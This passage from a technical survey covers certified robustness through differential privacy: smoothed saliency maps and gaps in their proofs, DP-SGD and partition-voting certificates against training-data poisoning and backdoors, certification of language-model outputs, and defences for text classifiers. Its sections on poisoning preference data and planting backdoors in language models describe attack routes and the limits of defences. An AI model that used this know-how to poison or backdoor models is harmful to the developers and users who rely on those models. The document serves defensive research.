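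The proof connects the noise to the overlap in three steps. The noise gives the noisy image a Rényi DP guarantee, and post-processing extends it to the ranking. The next step shows that the averaged map m changes no more than the noisy image does, as measured by Rényi divergence. Liu and colleagues call this property Rényi robustness and prove it with an inequality for sums of powers, but a shorter argument also works. The scores in m are non-negative and add up to 1, so m is a probability distribution over pixels. One can draw from it by taking one noisy copy, choosing rank j with probability v_j, and returning the pixel at that rank. This procedure is post-processing of the noisy image, so its output cannot have a larger divergence than the noisy image has.

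The last step finds the smallest divergence that could reduce the overlap below β. An attack would have to push k₀ = ⌊(1 − β)k⌋ + 1 pixels out of the top k. The change with the smallest divergence brings the last k₀ pixels of the top group level with the next k₀ pixels and leaves all the others in proportion. If S is this set of 2k₀ pixels, the smallest divergence is

ε(α) = −log(2k₀ · [(1/2k₀) · Σ_{i∈S} m_i^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α)) + Σ_{i∉S} m_i).

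For k = 1, this is the minimum divergence that Li and colleagues derived for labels, with two pixels in place of the two leading labels. With Gaussian noise, the map keeps an overlap of at least β under every attack with ℓ2 norm up to σ · √(2ε(α)/α), where α is chosen to make this bound as large as possible.

### Measured and guaranteed overlap

Liu and colleagues tested the method with the VGG-16 image classifier on photographs from VOC2007, which have a box drawn around each object. They set σ to 0.1 and b to 10 and averaged 50 noisy copies. The attacks changed every colour value by up to the size shown.

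| Attack size (infinity norm) | Measured overlap | Guaranteed overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.674 | 0.672 |
| 0.03 | 0.656 | 0.508 |
| 0.04 | 0.628 | 0.271 |

The measured figures probably overstate the method's robustness, because Liu and colleagues designed the attack against the plain gradient map and then transferred the altered image to the smoothed method. An attack aimed directly at the smoothed map would probably do more damage. The first row is therefore surprising, because if the guarantee of 0.672 were valid, an attack built for a different method would have come within 0.002 of the worst any attack could do.

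Under the same transferred attack, Rényi-Robust-Smooth had about 10% more overlap than Sparsified SmoothGrad. The gap was larger with few noisy copies: with 15, the overlaps were 60.8% and 47.7%, and with five, Rényi-Robust-Smooth had more than twice as much overlap. Its top pixels also fell inside the box around the object more often. These comparisons support the gradual scoring independently of the proof. The guarantees rely on the proof and refer to the exact average map. By Levine and colleagues' formula, using 50 copies can leave a pixel's average off by about 40% of the highest possible score.

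### A gap in the proof for norms above 2

Converting an ℓ2 guarantee to the infinity norm divides the attack size it covers by the square root of the number of values, the loss described above. Liu and colleagues claim to avoid this loss by matching the noise to the norm. The calculations below, which are original to this report, show that their proof omits the number of values and that the guarantees in the table do not hold.

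The proof uses a lemma about two generalised normal distributions whose centres lie L apart. At orders close to 1, for even b, the divergence between them is

(1/Γ(1/b)) · Σ C(b, 2i) · (L/s)^(2i) · Γ((b + 1 − 2i)/b), summed over i from 1 to b/2,

where Γ is the gamma function and C(b, 2i) is a binomial coefficient. This is correct for one colour value. The theorem then uses it for the whole image, but the noise on each value is independent, so the divergences of all the altered values add up.

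For b = 10 and σ = 0.1, the width s is 0.178. For an attack of size 8/256, the first three terms are 0.155, 0.027 and 0.001, and the total is 0.183 nats (the unit of divergence under natural logarithms). An infinity-norm attack can change all 150,528 values by 8/256, which gives about 27,600 nats.

The certificate holds only if the divergence is far smaller than this. For any map, ε(α) is at most log((2 − β)/β), apart from rounding in k₀. For an overlap of 0.508 this limit is 1.08 nats, and the actual divergence is more than 25,000 times the limit. The theorem includes a factor of e on the attack size for the infinity norm, to allow for the difference between that norm and the one that matches the noise. But this factor raises even the divergence for a single value to 3.1 nats, so the guarantee of 0.508 does not follow from the theorem as stated either.

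A better proof could not justify these figures, because the theorem makes no assumption about how the base method produces its map, and the claim is false for some methods. One such method adds up all the colour values and highlights the left half of the image if the total is below a threshold, and the right half otherwise. Adding 8/256 to every value raises the total by 4,704, while the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 39. If the threshold is halfway between the two totals, nearly every noisy copy of the original image gives the left half and nearly every noisy copy of the attacked image gives the right half. The averaged map flips completely, and the overlap falls to zero. Gradient maps of real networks do not behave like this, but a guarantee for them would have to use some fact about those networks.

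The Gaussian guarantee for ℓ2 attacks is unaffected. When b = 2, the lemma has only one term, which is proportional to the square of the change. Its sum over all the values is proportional to the squared ℓ2 norm of the attack, so the total divergence is αL²/(2σ²) whether the attacker changes one value or spreads the same ℓ2 norm over thousands. When b = 10 and the changes are small, the squared term is still the largest part of the divergence, so the total depends mainly on the ℓ2 norm even though the designer chose the noise for a different norm. The Laplace guarantee for ℓ1 attacks also holds, because spreading an attack of fixed ℓ1 norm over more values lowers its divergence.

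With the sum included and Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1, the method can guarantee an overlap of 0.508 against infinity-norm attacks of at most about 0.0004, or a tenth of one brightness step. The specially shaped noise with b = 10 does worse, with a limit of about 0.0002. For a given variance, Gaussian noise gives the smallest order-1 divergence under small shifts.

A journal version, *Certifiably robust interpretation via Rényi differential privacy* (2022), appeared in *Artificial Intelligence*. Its abstract still claims a guarantee for every norm from 1 to infinity and reports an improvement of about 12% in measured robustness. No proof can establish guarantees of the size in the table for arbitrary base methods with this noise, because the counterexample above rules them out.

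### Attention maps in vision transformers

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, applied the same approach to vision transformers, a newer kind of classifier. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes attention weights, which people often read as the importance of each patch. Hu and colleagues call a transformer faithful if, for every change to the image up to a given size, the top-k overlap between the attention weights for the original and changed images stays above β and the Rényi divergence between the two predictions stays below γ. They add Gaussian noise to the image, remove it with a diffusion model, and pass the result to an ordinary transformer.

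Their theorem sets a minimum for the noise variance. To keep the predictions within γ against ℓ2 attacks of size R, σ² must be at least αR²/(2γ), and the condition on the attention map has the same form. For infinity-norm attacks they multiply the required variance by the number of values, which is the factor missing from Liu and colleagues' proof. (They describe the protected region as shrinking by that number. Since R appears squared in the formula, it shrinks by the square root.)

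The main experiments lie far outside what this theorem covers. Both the noise level and the attack size were 8/255, and on an image with 150,528 values that attack produces a divergence of about 75,000 nats, even at orders close to 1. The results are therefore evidence only about one particular attack. In a separate test of the certified region, Hu and colleagues changed the prediction for 23% of images at 1.5 times the certified radius and for 64% at twice that radius.

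Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, tried to reproduce both the mathematics and the experiments. They examined two of the theorems and could not verify either as stated. Under the first, the label stays the same if γ is at most a certain value. They found a counterexample and corrected the theorem by requiring γ to be strictly less than that value, a small change that excludes a tie. The published proof of the second theorem, on the noise level, relies on a condition called utility robustness, which the paper never defines. The expression for the attention map nevertheless appears to be right. If the attention weights are non-negative and add up to 1, solving the minimisation directly gives Hu and colleagues' formula, with the divergence taken in the opposite direction from Liu and colleagues'. The revised theorem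 in the reproduction mistakenly makes the required noise level a maximum instead of a minimum.

Kurek and colleagues broadly reproduced the experimental results. To score a map, both groups compared it with the outline of the object in the photograph. With the explanation method that Hu and colleagues favoured, smoothing raised the share of correctly marked pixels under attack from 73% to 76% in the original study and to 77% in the reproduction. But with plain attention weights on another transformer, DeiT, smoothing reduced that share from 66% to 60%. In Hu and colleagues' main table, each baseline method scores exactly two points higher than the one before it on every segmentation measure, for all three datasets and all three transformers. Kurek and colleagues did not find this pattern. They worked from outdated public code because Hu and colleagues did not supply the newer version.

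Smoothing also increased the running time more than tenfold in some cases, even though Kurek and colleagues used only two noisy copies per image in these tests. They reject the original claim that the method is efficient enough for large-scale use.

### Certifying each pixel separately

A doctor cannot tell from a single overlap figure which part of a map to trust. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) certifies each pixel separately. The method marks every pixel of each noisy copy as inside or outside the top K%, for a chosen K, and counts the votes. A pixel gets a certificate if more than 75% of the votes agree. With σ = 0.15, this certifies it against ℓ2 attacks of size σ · Φ⁻¹(0.75), or 0.10. The remaining pixels appear in grey, so the reader can see where the map might change.

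The method works with any attribution technique that gives each pixel a score. Anani and colleagues compared twelve of them on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images and 100 noisy copies of each. Plain gradient maps and most other techniques that trace a score back through the network to the pixels had almost no certified pixels. RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did much better. RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the score changes, so it already averages over many altered copies. LRP divides the label's score among the pixels by working backwards through the layers. Coarser maps, computed at the network's final layer and enlarged to fit the image, were generally more stable than detailed ones.

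### Adding features to an explanation

Another kind of certificate concerns whether the prediction depends on the rest of the image when the explanation is held fixed. Suppose an explanation selects a quarter of the patches in a photograph, and the classifier still recognises a goldfish from those patches alone. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, show a case in which restoring one more patch changes the prediction to an axolotl. They call an explanation incrementally stable with radius r if adding any r further features leaves the prediction unchanged.

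Gaussian noise does not suit this problem, because it can let hidden features show through. Xue and colleagues instead hide features at random, keeping each one with probability λ, and average the classifier's scores. An added feature can affect a score only when it survives this step, so it shifts the average by at most λ. If p and q are the two highest average scores, the certified radius is

r = (p − q)/(2λ).

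This rule is the same as PixelDP's decision rule with ε = 0 and δ = rλ, although Xue and colleagues do not derive it from DP. Adding r features changes the probability of any event by at most rλ, which is a (0, rλ)-DP guarantee. With these values, PixelDP's rule becomes p > q + 2rλ.

The formula also limits the certified radius according to how much of the image the classifier sees. Since p − q cannot exceed 1, the radius is at most 1/(2λ). If the classifier sees a quarter of the patches on average, the certified radius of any explanation is at most two. A radius of ten requires a classifier that sees at most 5% of the patches on average.

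Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) consider this too great a drawback, and in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* they weaken the guarantee instead. Their measure, soft stability, is the share of all possible additions of up to r features that leave the prediction unchanged. They estimate it by running the original classifier, without smoothing, on randomly drawn additions. About 150 runs give the share to within 0.1 with 90% confidence, regardless of image size. The measure can also distinguish between similar explanations. In one example, two standard methods selected largely the same features, but one selection was much more stable.

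A high share does not protect against an attacker. If an image has 64 patches and the explanation selects 16, there are 18,473 ways to add up to three more. A share of 99% allows about 185 additions that change the prediction, and an attacker needs only one. Jin and colleagues also present a test for the strict kind of stability, based on a run of samples in which the prediction never changes. Passing it shows only that failures are rare, since a finite sample can miss the few additions that change the prediction. Soft stability therefore measures how well an explanation holds up under typical additions, and it suits uses in which nobody is choosing the additions to cause harm.

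### Stable explanations can be wrong

An explanation is usually called faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Hu and colleagues use the word for transformers that meet their stability conditions, and Kurek and colleagues object that "robust" would be more accurate. The objection is fair because the definition doesn't compare the explanation with the model's computation. For example, a method that highlights the centre of every image has perfect top-k overlap under any attack, whatever the model computes.

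Anani and colleagues found that explanations with more certified pixels were not always better at locating the relevant part of an image. They joined four images of different classes into a two-by-two grid and checked whether the certified pixels for a class fell in the right quarter. Gradient maps taken at the final layer of one network, ResNet-18, had some of the highest shares of certified pixels but located the right quarter no better than chance. These maps were very stable because they showed nearly the same grid-like pattern whatever the image contained. Gradient maps taken at the input layer had almost no certified pixels, but the few they had were usually in the right quarter.

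It is harder to test whether an explanation accurately reflects the model than whether it is stable. One common test deletes the highlighted pixels and measures how far the model's confidence falls. The uninformative final-layer maps did well on this test, probably because deleting pixels in a grid pattern damages the image enough to confuse the classifier wherever the real evidence lies. Another test compares the map with the outline of the object, but this can reject an accurate map. If a classifier recognises boats mainly by the water around them, an accurate map should highlight the water and so fail the test.

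Smoothing also changes what the map explains, because an averaged map describes how the model behaves across many noisy copies of an image. If the deployed system labels the image with the ordinary model and uses smoothing only for the explanation, the certified map may remain stable even when an attack has changed the evidence the model relies on.

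## Certifying predictions against altered training data

The certificates described so far protect a trained model against changes to its input. An attacker can also alter the model's training data, which is called poisoning. Developers often collect this data from the public web or from users, so an attacker may be able to insert a few bad examples without breaking into any system. The poisoned model can behave normally on most inputs and fail only on those the attacker chose.

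The DP guarantee already covers a change to any one training example, so DP training needs no adaptation for this threat. A developer who uses it to protect people's privacy therefore also limits what a poisoner can achieve. Post-processing preserves the guarantee, so the limit also applies to the label the model gives any particular test image.

### DP training as a defence

The usual algorithm is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), the subject of Abadi, Chu and colleagues (2016), *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient, which shows how to adjust the weights to reduce the error on that batch, and moves the weights a little way in that direction. DP-SGD limits the influence of each example in four steps:

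1. Draw a batch at random, including each training example with a small probability γ.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch, and shrink any whose ℓ2 norm exceeds a limit C.
3. Add up these gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC.
4. Move the weights along the noisy sum, and start again with a new batch.

One example can change the sum by at most C, so each round is a Gaussian mechanism. The random batches strengthen the guarantee because most of them omit any given example. Software then adds up the privacy loss over thousands of rounds. With γ = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Abadi and colleagues obtain an ε of 1.26 after 100 passes through the data, compared with 9.34 from the standard advanced composition theorem.

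Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, use this guarantee to defend against poisoning. They model the attacker as minimising an objective, averaged over the randomness of training, and prove that altering k examples cannot reduce a non-negative objective by more than a factor of e^(kε). The proof applies the DP inequality once for each altered example, as in group privacy. The theorem limits how far the top label's score on a test image can fall if the objective is that score, and how far a rival label's score can rise if the objective is minus the rival's score.

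Let p and q be the average scores of the top label and the runner-up over all the models that training might produce. Together, the two limits show that no attack on k examples can change the label as long as p > e^(2kε) · q, or

k < ln(p/q) / (2ε).

This is PixelDP's rule with δ = 0. For scores of 0.9 and 0.1, half of ln 9 is 1.10, so the certificate covers one altered example at ε = 1 and ten at ε = 0.1. A δ of 10⁻⁵ changes neither count. As with images, the rule is looser than necessary. The other labels have a total score of 0.1 before any examples are altered, and DP keeps that total below one half until kε reaches 1.61, which covers 16 examples at ε = 0.1 but still only one at ε = 1. At the ε of 1.26 from the example above, the simple rule does not cover even one altered example.

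Ma and colleagues also built attacks on two kinds of differentially private learner. The attacks succeeded when they altered enough examples, but they did less damage than the theoretical bound allows. This could mean that the bound is loose or that better attacks exist.

To estimate p and q, the certifier has to train the model many times, since each sample is now a whole training run. A developer who trains once and deploys the result has a weaker assurance. Poisoning can only slightly change the probability that training produces a model with the right answer, but the one deployed model may still be wrong. DP training also reduces accuracy. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, describes this loss as often significant and adds that DP-SGD can amplify existing biases.

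### Several altered examples at once

Applying the guarantee for one example k times overstates how much k altered examples can change a sum with Gaussian noise. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2022) uses the general group rule for Rényi DP, which also overstates the change. For 8 examples, the rule multiplies the divergence by 27 and divides the order by 8. An exact calculation for Gaussian noise without random batches gives a factor of 8 at the same reduced order.

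*Enhancing the Antidote* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2023) aims to improve the certificate by analysing the whole group of altered examples directly. A round of DP-SGD can be affected only if its batch contains at least one of the r altered examples, which has probability 1 − (1 − γ)^r. The paper's bound in effect treats the group as one example that appears with this higher probability. Saxena and colleagues found an error in the proof. A batch may contain several altered examples, which together can shift the sum by several times C, but the proof allows for a shift of only C.

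Saxena and colleagues correct the bound by dividing the noise level by r. The corrected bound is valid but very pessimistic, because it assumes that a batch with any altered examples contains all of them. In the CIFAR-10 experiment described below, if ten examples were altered, two or more would appear in the same batch only about once in 3,400 rounds. Yet the corrected bound can no longer certify scores of 0.9 and 0.1 against ten changes.

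Their own method instead uses the exact probability of each number of altered examples in a batch. Software uses these probabilities to compute the privacy profile of one round, which gives the smallest δ for each ε, and then combines the profiles of all the rounds. It repeats the calculation for each of the R + 1 ways to divide R changes into additions and removals.

For their main CIFAR-10 experiment, Saxena and colleagues used batches of about 128 images, noise of σ = 3 and eight passes through 50,000 images. They found that each round behaves much like plain Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ/γ, in units of one example's largest effect. This standard deviation is about 1,170 for one round and falls to 1,170/√3,125, or about 21, over 3,125 rounds. For scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the Cohen formula gives a radius of 1.28 standard deviations, which is about 26 additions or removals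 after a small allowance for batches that contain several altered examples. The simple group rule covers only six or seven, because ε is about 0.16 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

The same calculation gives about 28 changes for their MNIST experiment, which has 60,000 training images. Longer training weakens the guarantee. On CIFAR-10, 15 passes through the data instead of eight would reduce the figure from 26 to about 19. Saxena and colleagues report higher certified accuracy with their method than with Rényi accounting. But they started from a network already trained on ImageNet, so their certificates assume that nobody poisoned ImageNet.

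### Voting among models trained on separate data

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) had already used a rival approach to certify individual predictions against changes to training labels, in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*. Their classifier gives the answer that would win a vote among models trained on data with randomly flipped labels. For linear models, they could calculate the result of the vote without training an ensemble.

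*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) extended certification to arbitrary changes in the training data. Its method, DPA, uses a fixed rule, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, to assign each example to one of N partitions. It trains one model on each partition and returns the label with the most votes. Adding or removing an example affects one partition and so at most one vote. To change the prediction, an attacker must therefore alter at least half as many partitions as the top label's lead in votes. If 90 of 100 models choose the top label and the other 10 choose the runner-up, the certificate covers 39 or 40 changes, depending on how the system breaks ties.

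The certificate involves no sampling error, because the developer trains every model and counts every vote. Training must be fully reproducible, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each partition and fix the random seed. Altering an example counts as two changes, because the altered version may fall in a different partition.

| Training data | Partitions | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model | Changes covered for at least half of test images |
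|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 77.0% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 49.5% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 56.4% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | 23.2% | none |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 73.9% | 20 |

Using more partitions raises the largest possible certificate, N/2, but leaves each model with less training data. Twenty examples per model are enough for a good vote on digits but not on photographs. If the attacker can change only labels, every model can learn general features from the full set of unlabelled images. A version of DPA that does this certifies predictions against 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10 with 89% accuracy, compared with 175 for Rosenfeld and colleagues' method.

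Later voting schemes improve on these figures only modestly. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) certifies up to 3.9% more test images on CIFAR-10. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests why larger gains may be impossible. It conjectures that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to classify a test image correctly, a training set of M examples can tolerate only about M/n poisoned ones. DPA with the most data-efficient learner comes within a constant factor of that limit.

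Levine and Feizi's certificate is also a DP certificate, although they did not use DP. Suppose a mechanism picks one of the N partitions at random and trains a model on it. R changes affect at most R partitions, so the mechanism is (0, R/N)-DP. With ε = 0, PixelDP's rule then becomes p > q + 2R/N, which is the DPA certificate except in how ties are handled.

### Backdoors

In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters both the training data and the test input. The attacker adds training images that carry a small trigger, such as a coloured square, and gives them a chosen label. The model learns to associate the trigger with the label, and the attacker later adds the trigger to a test image.

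Voting defences cover such attacks if the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data, an assumption stated in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). This is plausible when the trigger is a meaningless square. But an attacker could choose a trigger that would also mislead a clean model, and guaranteeing against that requires a certificate that covers changes to the training data and the input together.

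Saxena and colleagues obtain one by treating training and prediction as two random steps and composing their guarantees. For DPA with noise on the test image, they prove a simple formula for the joint privacy profile:

δ_joint(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ_test(ε).

With probability R/N, the randomly chosen model comes from an altered partition, and the guarantee allows it to give any answer. Otherwise only the noise on the test image matters. The corresponding trade-off function is

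f_joint(a) = (1 − R/N) · f_test(a / (1 − R/N)) for a ≤ 1 − R/N,

and zero for larger a. As before, the label is safe if f_joint(1 − p) > 1 − f_joint(q).

The table shows the results of this test for 100 partitions with vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, averaged over the models and the noisy copies of the test image. σ is the noise on the test image.

| Changes to the training data | Largest certified ℓ2 change to the test image |
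|---|---|
| 0 | 1.28σ |
| 10 | 1.08σ |
| 20 | 0.83σ |
| 30 | 0.50σ |
| 39 | 0.06σ |

In Saxena and colleagues' theorem, replacing an example counts as one change. With Levine and Feizi's way of assigning examples to partitions, it should count as two, because the new example may go to a different partition from the old one.

With DP-SGD, both sources of noise are approximately Gaussian, so the squares of the two shifts add. In the CIFAR-10 example, making 13 changes to the training data, half the maximum, reduces the certified change to the test image only from 1.28σ to about 1.1σ. These figures assume the same vote shares throughout, but in practice noise on the test image makes the votes less decisive.

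Rose and Oprea describe the attacker differently, setting separate limits on the number of altered training examples, the change to each example's features, the change to its label and the change to the test image. Their attacker can replace examples but cannot add or remove any. The defence draws a small random sample of the training set, called a bag, adds noise to the sampled examples and trains a model on the result. It repeats this many times and takes a vote of the models' predictions on noisy copies of the test image. Because the noise is added to the data, the defence works with any training algorithm.

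Suppose an attacker has altered m of the n training examples, and each bag contains k draws. The number s of altered examples in a bag follows a binomial distribution with mean km/n. If the attacker can change each altered training image by at most t in the ℓ2 norm, and the test image by at most u, the total shift for that bag is at most √(s·t² + u²). Rose and Oprea compute the divergence for each value of s and average over the binomial distribution, which lets them use the f-divergence certificate described earlier.

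An older defence, RAB, adds noise to the whole training set, so it must hide all m changes at once. If 100 of 10,000 examples are altered, the shift RAB must hide is 10t, while a bag of 100 examples contains one altered example on average. On the task of telling 1s from 7s, with t = u = 1 and labels unchanged, RAB certifies almost nothing once the attacker alters more than 0.5% of the training data. Rose and Oprea's method still has a certified accuracy above 45% when 2% is altered.

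The advantage depends on the attacker making only small changes to each example. On MNIST, when the test image is unchanged, the certificate at t = 1 is much larger than the one for an attacker with no such limit, but by t = 2 the two are almost the same. It is then better to leave out the noise and rely on small bags to exclude most of the poisoned examples. Rose and Oprea's certificate is therefore more useful against an attacker who can make only subtle changes, while Saxena and colleagues' DP-SGD certificate is more useful against one who can insert arbitrary examples. Adding noise to the labels helped only on tasks with two classes. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

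### Certifying generated text

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) explain why a separate DPA certificate for each token is not enough. Suppose an ensemble writes "Add 2.3g", and the certificate for "2.3g" covers 50 changes to the training data while that for "Add" covers five. The models voted for "2.3g" after reading "Add", so the certificate for "2.3g" applies only when "Add" comes first. An attacker who makes six changes might turn "Add" into "Pipette", and that certificate would then no longer apply.

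To solve this, Ghitu and Wicker have the ensemble vote on every token before any model continues, and they certify the opening of the answer only up to the smallest of its tokens' certificates. In this example, the two-token opening has a certificate of five changes. They call this property stability. The models can instead write whole phrases and vote on those, which is faster, but long phrases split the vote because the models word them differently.

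Stability is often stricter than a user needs, since many changes of wording are harmless. Ghitu and Wicker therefore define a second property, validity, which holds when the attacker cannot make the ensemble produce a specified harmful text. Suppose 12 of 20 models vote for one token, eight for another and none for the harmful one. Changing two votes could tie the first two tokens, which might change the output. The attacker would have to change at least seven votes, taking some from each of those tokens, to tie the harmful token for first place. The attacker has to win the vote on every token in a harmful phrase to force the whole phrase.

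Ghitu and Wicker tested this on models they trained to follow human preferences, using Anthropic's public collection of preferred and rejected answers. The table gives their results for 20 copies of OLMo-1B, a small open model. In the run-off method in the second and third rows, the models vote again between the two leading options (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023, *Run-Off Election*).

| Guarantee | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
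|---|---|---|---|
| First token cannot change, ordinary vote | 94.6% | 70.2% | 45.5% |
| First token cannot change, run-off | 100% | 96.3% | 62.0% |
| Average number of opening tokens that cannot change, run-off | 8.1 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Attacker cannot force the first token of the harmful answer | 100% | 99.1% | 54.8% |
| Average number of tokens before the attacker can force the harmful text | 20.8 | 19.3 | 9.2 |

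Certifying 100 prompts together raises the last figure from 9.2 to 22.9 tokens, because the attacker must use the same changes against all of them. That result is an average, so it does not guarantee the answer to any particular prompt.

In a larger test, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of software tool use among 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model. For the median request, an attacker would need at least 249 changes to the training data to make the ensemble call a different tool, close to the maximum of 250. That is 0.5% of the examples if the attacker adds or removes them, or half that if the attacker replaces them and each replacement counts as two changes. The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before this training, so many of the calls that an attacker could not change were wrong. Running the models one after another on a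 single processor took 150 seconds per request instead of 0.3.

The ensembles also resisted a real attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than the certificates cover. The attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single OLMo-1B model, but at most 5.7% against the ensemble.

### From fine-tuning to pretraining

All these results for language models concern fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training. Every copy in the ensemble starts from the same pretrained model, so all of them would contain any backdoor planted during pretraining, and the certificate would not cover it.

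DPA does not scale to pretraining datasets, which can contain billions of documents. Ghitu and Wicker cite research in which attackers planted backdoors by corrupting 0.01% of the training data. That is 100,000 documents in a corpus of a billion. Since N partitions can cover at most N/2 changes, a certificate would require at least 200,000 models, each trained on about 5,000 documents.

For DP-SGD, if the noise, batch size and number of passes stay the same, the number of changes a certificate covers grows with the square root of the size of the training set, so the share of the data it covers shrinks. With one pass through a billion documents, batches of 1,000 and σ = 3, a certificate based on vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1 would cover about 3,800 documents, or 0.0004% of the corpus. A developer would need 66 complete pretraining runs that all gave the same answer just to establish that the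 top answer has a probability of at least 0.9, with the usual one-in-a-thousand chance of error.

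## Text classifiers under word changes

An attacker who wants a spam message to get past a filter can reword it. The noise that protects images does not help here, because a computer stores each word as an entry number in a vocabulary list. Adding 0.3 to an entry number produces nothing meaningful, and neighbouring numbers usually belong to unrelated words. Texts also vary in length. Inserting one word shifts all the later ones, so two nearly identical messages can look completely different when compared position by position.

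Language models convert each word into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a designer can add Gaussian noise to these numbers. Text-CRS, a system from 2024, does this. Its certificates cover small changes to the embeddings, but replacing a word with an arbitrary other word can change its embedding by a large amount. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) argues that Text-CRS guarantees nothing against even one arbitrary word edit if the text has more than two words.

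DP does not require Gaussian noise, so most methods for text instead swap words for random synonyms, mask them or delete them.

### Random synonyms

SAFER, which Mao Ye, Chengyue Gong and Qiang Liu published in 2020, smooths a classifier by replacing every word with a random member of its synonym set. Its certificate depends on how much the original word's synonym set overlaps with that of the attacker's replacement. If the two sets are the same size and share 90% of their words, the random picks from them can agree 90% of the time.

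Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy*, applied PixelDP's argument to text. Their system, WordDP, is meant to withstand an attacker who replaces up to L words with synonyms from a fixed table. WordDP considers every sentence that such replacements can produce and picks one with the exponential mechanism, a standard DP method for choosing from a list. The mechanism gives each candidate a score u and picks it with probability proportional to

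exp(εu / (2s)),

where s is the most that any candidate's score can differ between neighbouring inputs. WordDP gives the highest scores to sentences that barely change the base model's output. All scores lie between 1/e and 1, so s is 1 − 1/e, and the most likely candidate is at most e^(ε/2) times as likely as the least likely one. At ε = 1 that is a factor of 1.65, so the choice is close to uniform.

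The classifier averages the base model's scores over the chosen sentences and applies PixelDP's rule with δ = 0, which is p > e^(2ε) · q. With two labels, the top label needs 88% of the total score at ε = 1 and 95% at ε = 1.5. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, WordDP could certify almost nothing once ε reached about 1.5.

Running the base model on every candidate sentence is impossible, since 40 words with four synonyms each give about 10²⁸ candidates. WordDP instead draws candidates uniformly and weights each prediction by the exponential formula, which takes one model run per sample and one for the original text.

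WordDP's proof has a gap. The exponential mechanism satisfies ε-DP only if both inputs have the same list of candidates, but WordDP builds its list around the text it receives. If an attacker has replaced L words, some candidates for the attacked text differ from the original in 2L words, and the original's list does not contain them. WordDP can then produce sentences from one text that it could never produce from the other, which pure DP forbids at any ε. A symptom of the problem is that L does not appear in the decision rule, so the rule is no stricter when the attacker can replace more words. On AG News, a collection of short news articles, certified accuracy mostly rose as L increased.

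The two lists do match if L is at least the length of the text and synonyms form closed groups, in which every word has the same synonyms as every other. Wang and colleagues assume such groups. With such groups, however, a developer could replace each word with a fixed representative of its group, and synonym attacks would have no effect, even without noise. Real synonyms do not form closed groups. For example, "hard" can mean "difficult" or "solid", which are not synonyms of each other. SAFER allows for this by measuring the overlap.

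The experiments also give reason for caution. Wang and colleagues used an attack called PWWS, which swaps in synonyms chosen to change the label, and measured how often the classifier was right about the attacked versions of texts it had certified. At its best setting, WordDP reached 97.2% on IMDB, compared with 72.7% for SAFER. On AG News the figures were 71.9% and 64.7%. Since the classifier was right about nearly all the unattacked texts, these figures should have been close to 100% if the certificates were valid. PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, whereas WordDP's table comes from GloVe, a set of word embeddings. Part of the shortfall may therefore come from attacks that used words the certificate did not cover.

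WordDP's clear advantage was speed. It took 3 to 6 seconds per text, while SAFER took 97 to 230 seconds because it has to compute the overlaps.

### Masking most of the words

RanMASK, which Jiehang Zeng and colleagues released in 2021, replaces a random selection of words in each copy of the input text with a blank marker, so it needs no synonym table. The method adapts an earlier defence by Levine and Feizi that hides random pixels of an image. Its certificates cover any replacement of a limited number of words, whatever the new words mean.

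Masking gives a DP guarantee with ε = 0. Suppose a message has n words, s of them stay visible in each copy, and the attacker has replaced d words. Choose the same visible positions for the original and the attacked message. If none of the replaced words is visible, the two copies are identical. The probability of any event can therefore differ between the two messages by at most the chance that at least one replaced word is visible, which is

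δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s positions out of n. PixelDP's rule is then p − q > 2δ, as it was for hidden image features. For two labels, this means that the top label's score must stay above one half after losing δ.

Take a 200-word message with 20 visible words and a top score of 0.95.

| Words replaced | Chance that at least one is visible (δ) | Lowest possible top score |
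|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.850 |
| 3 | 0.272 | 0.678 |
| 5 | 0.413 | 0.537 |
| 6 | 0.473 | 0.477 |

The certificate covers five replaced words but not six. Even a unanimous vote would cover only six, because δ is 0.527 at seven.

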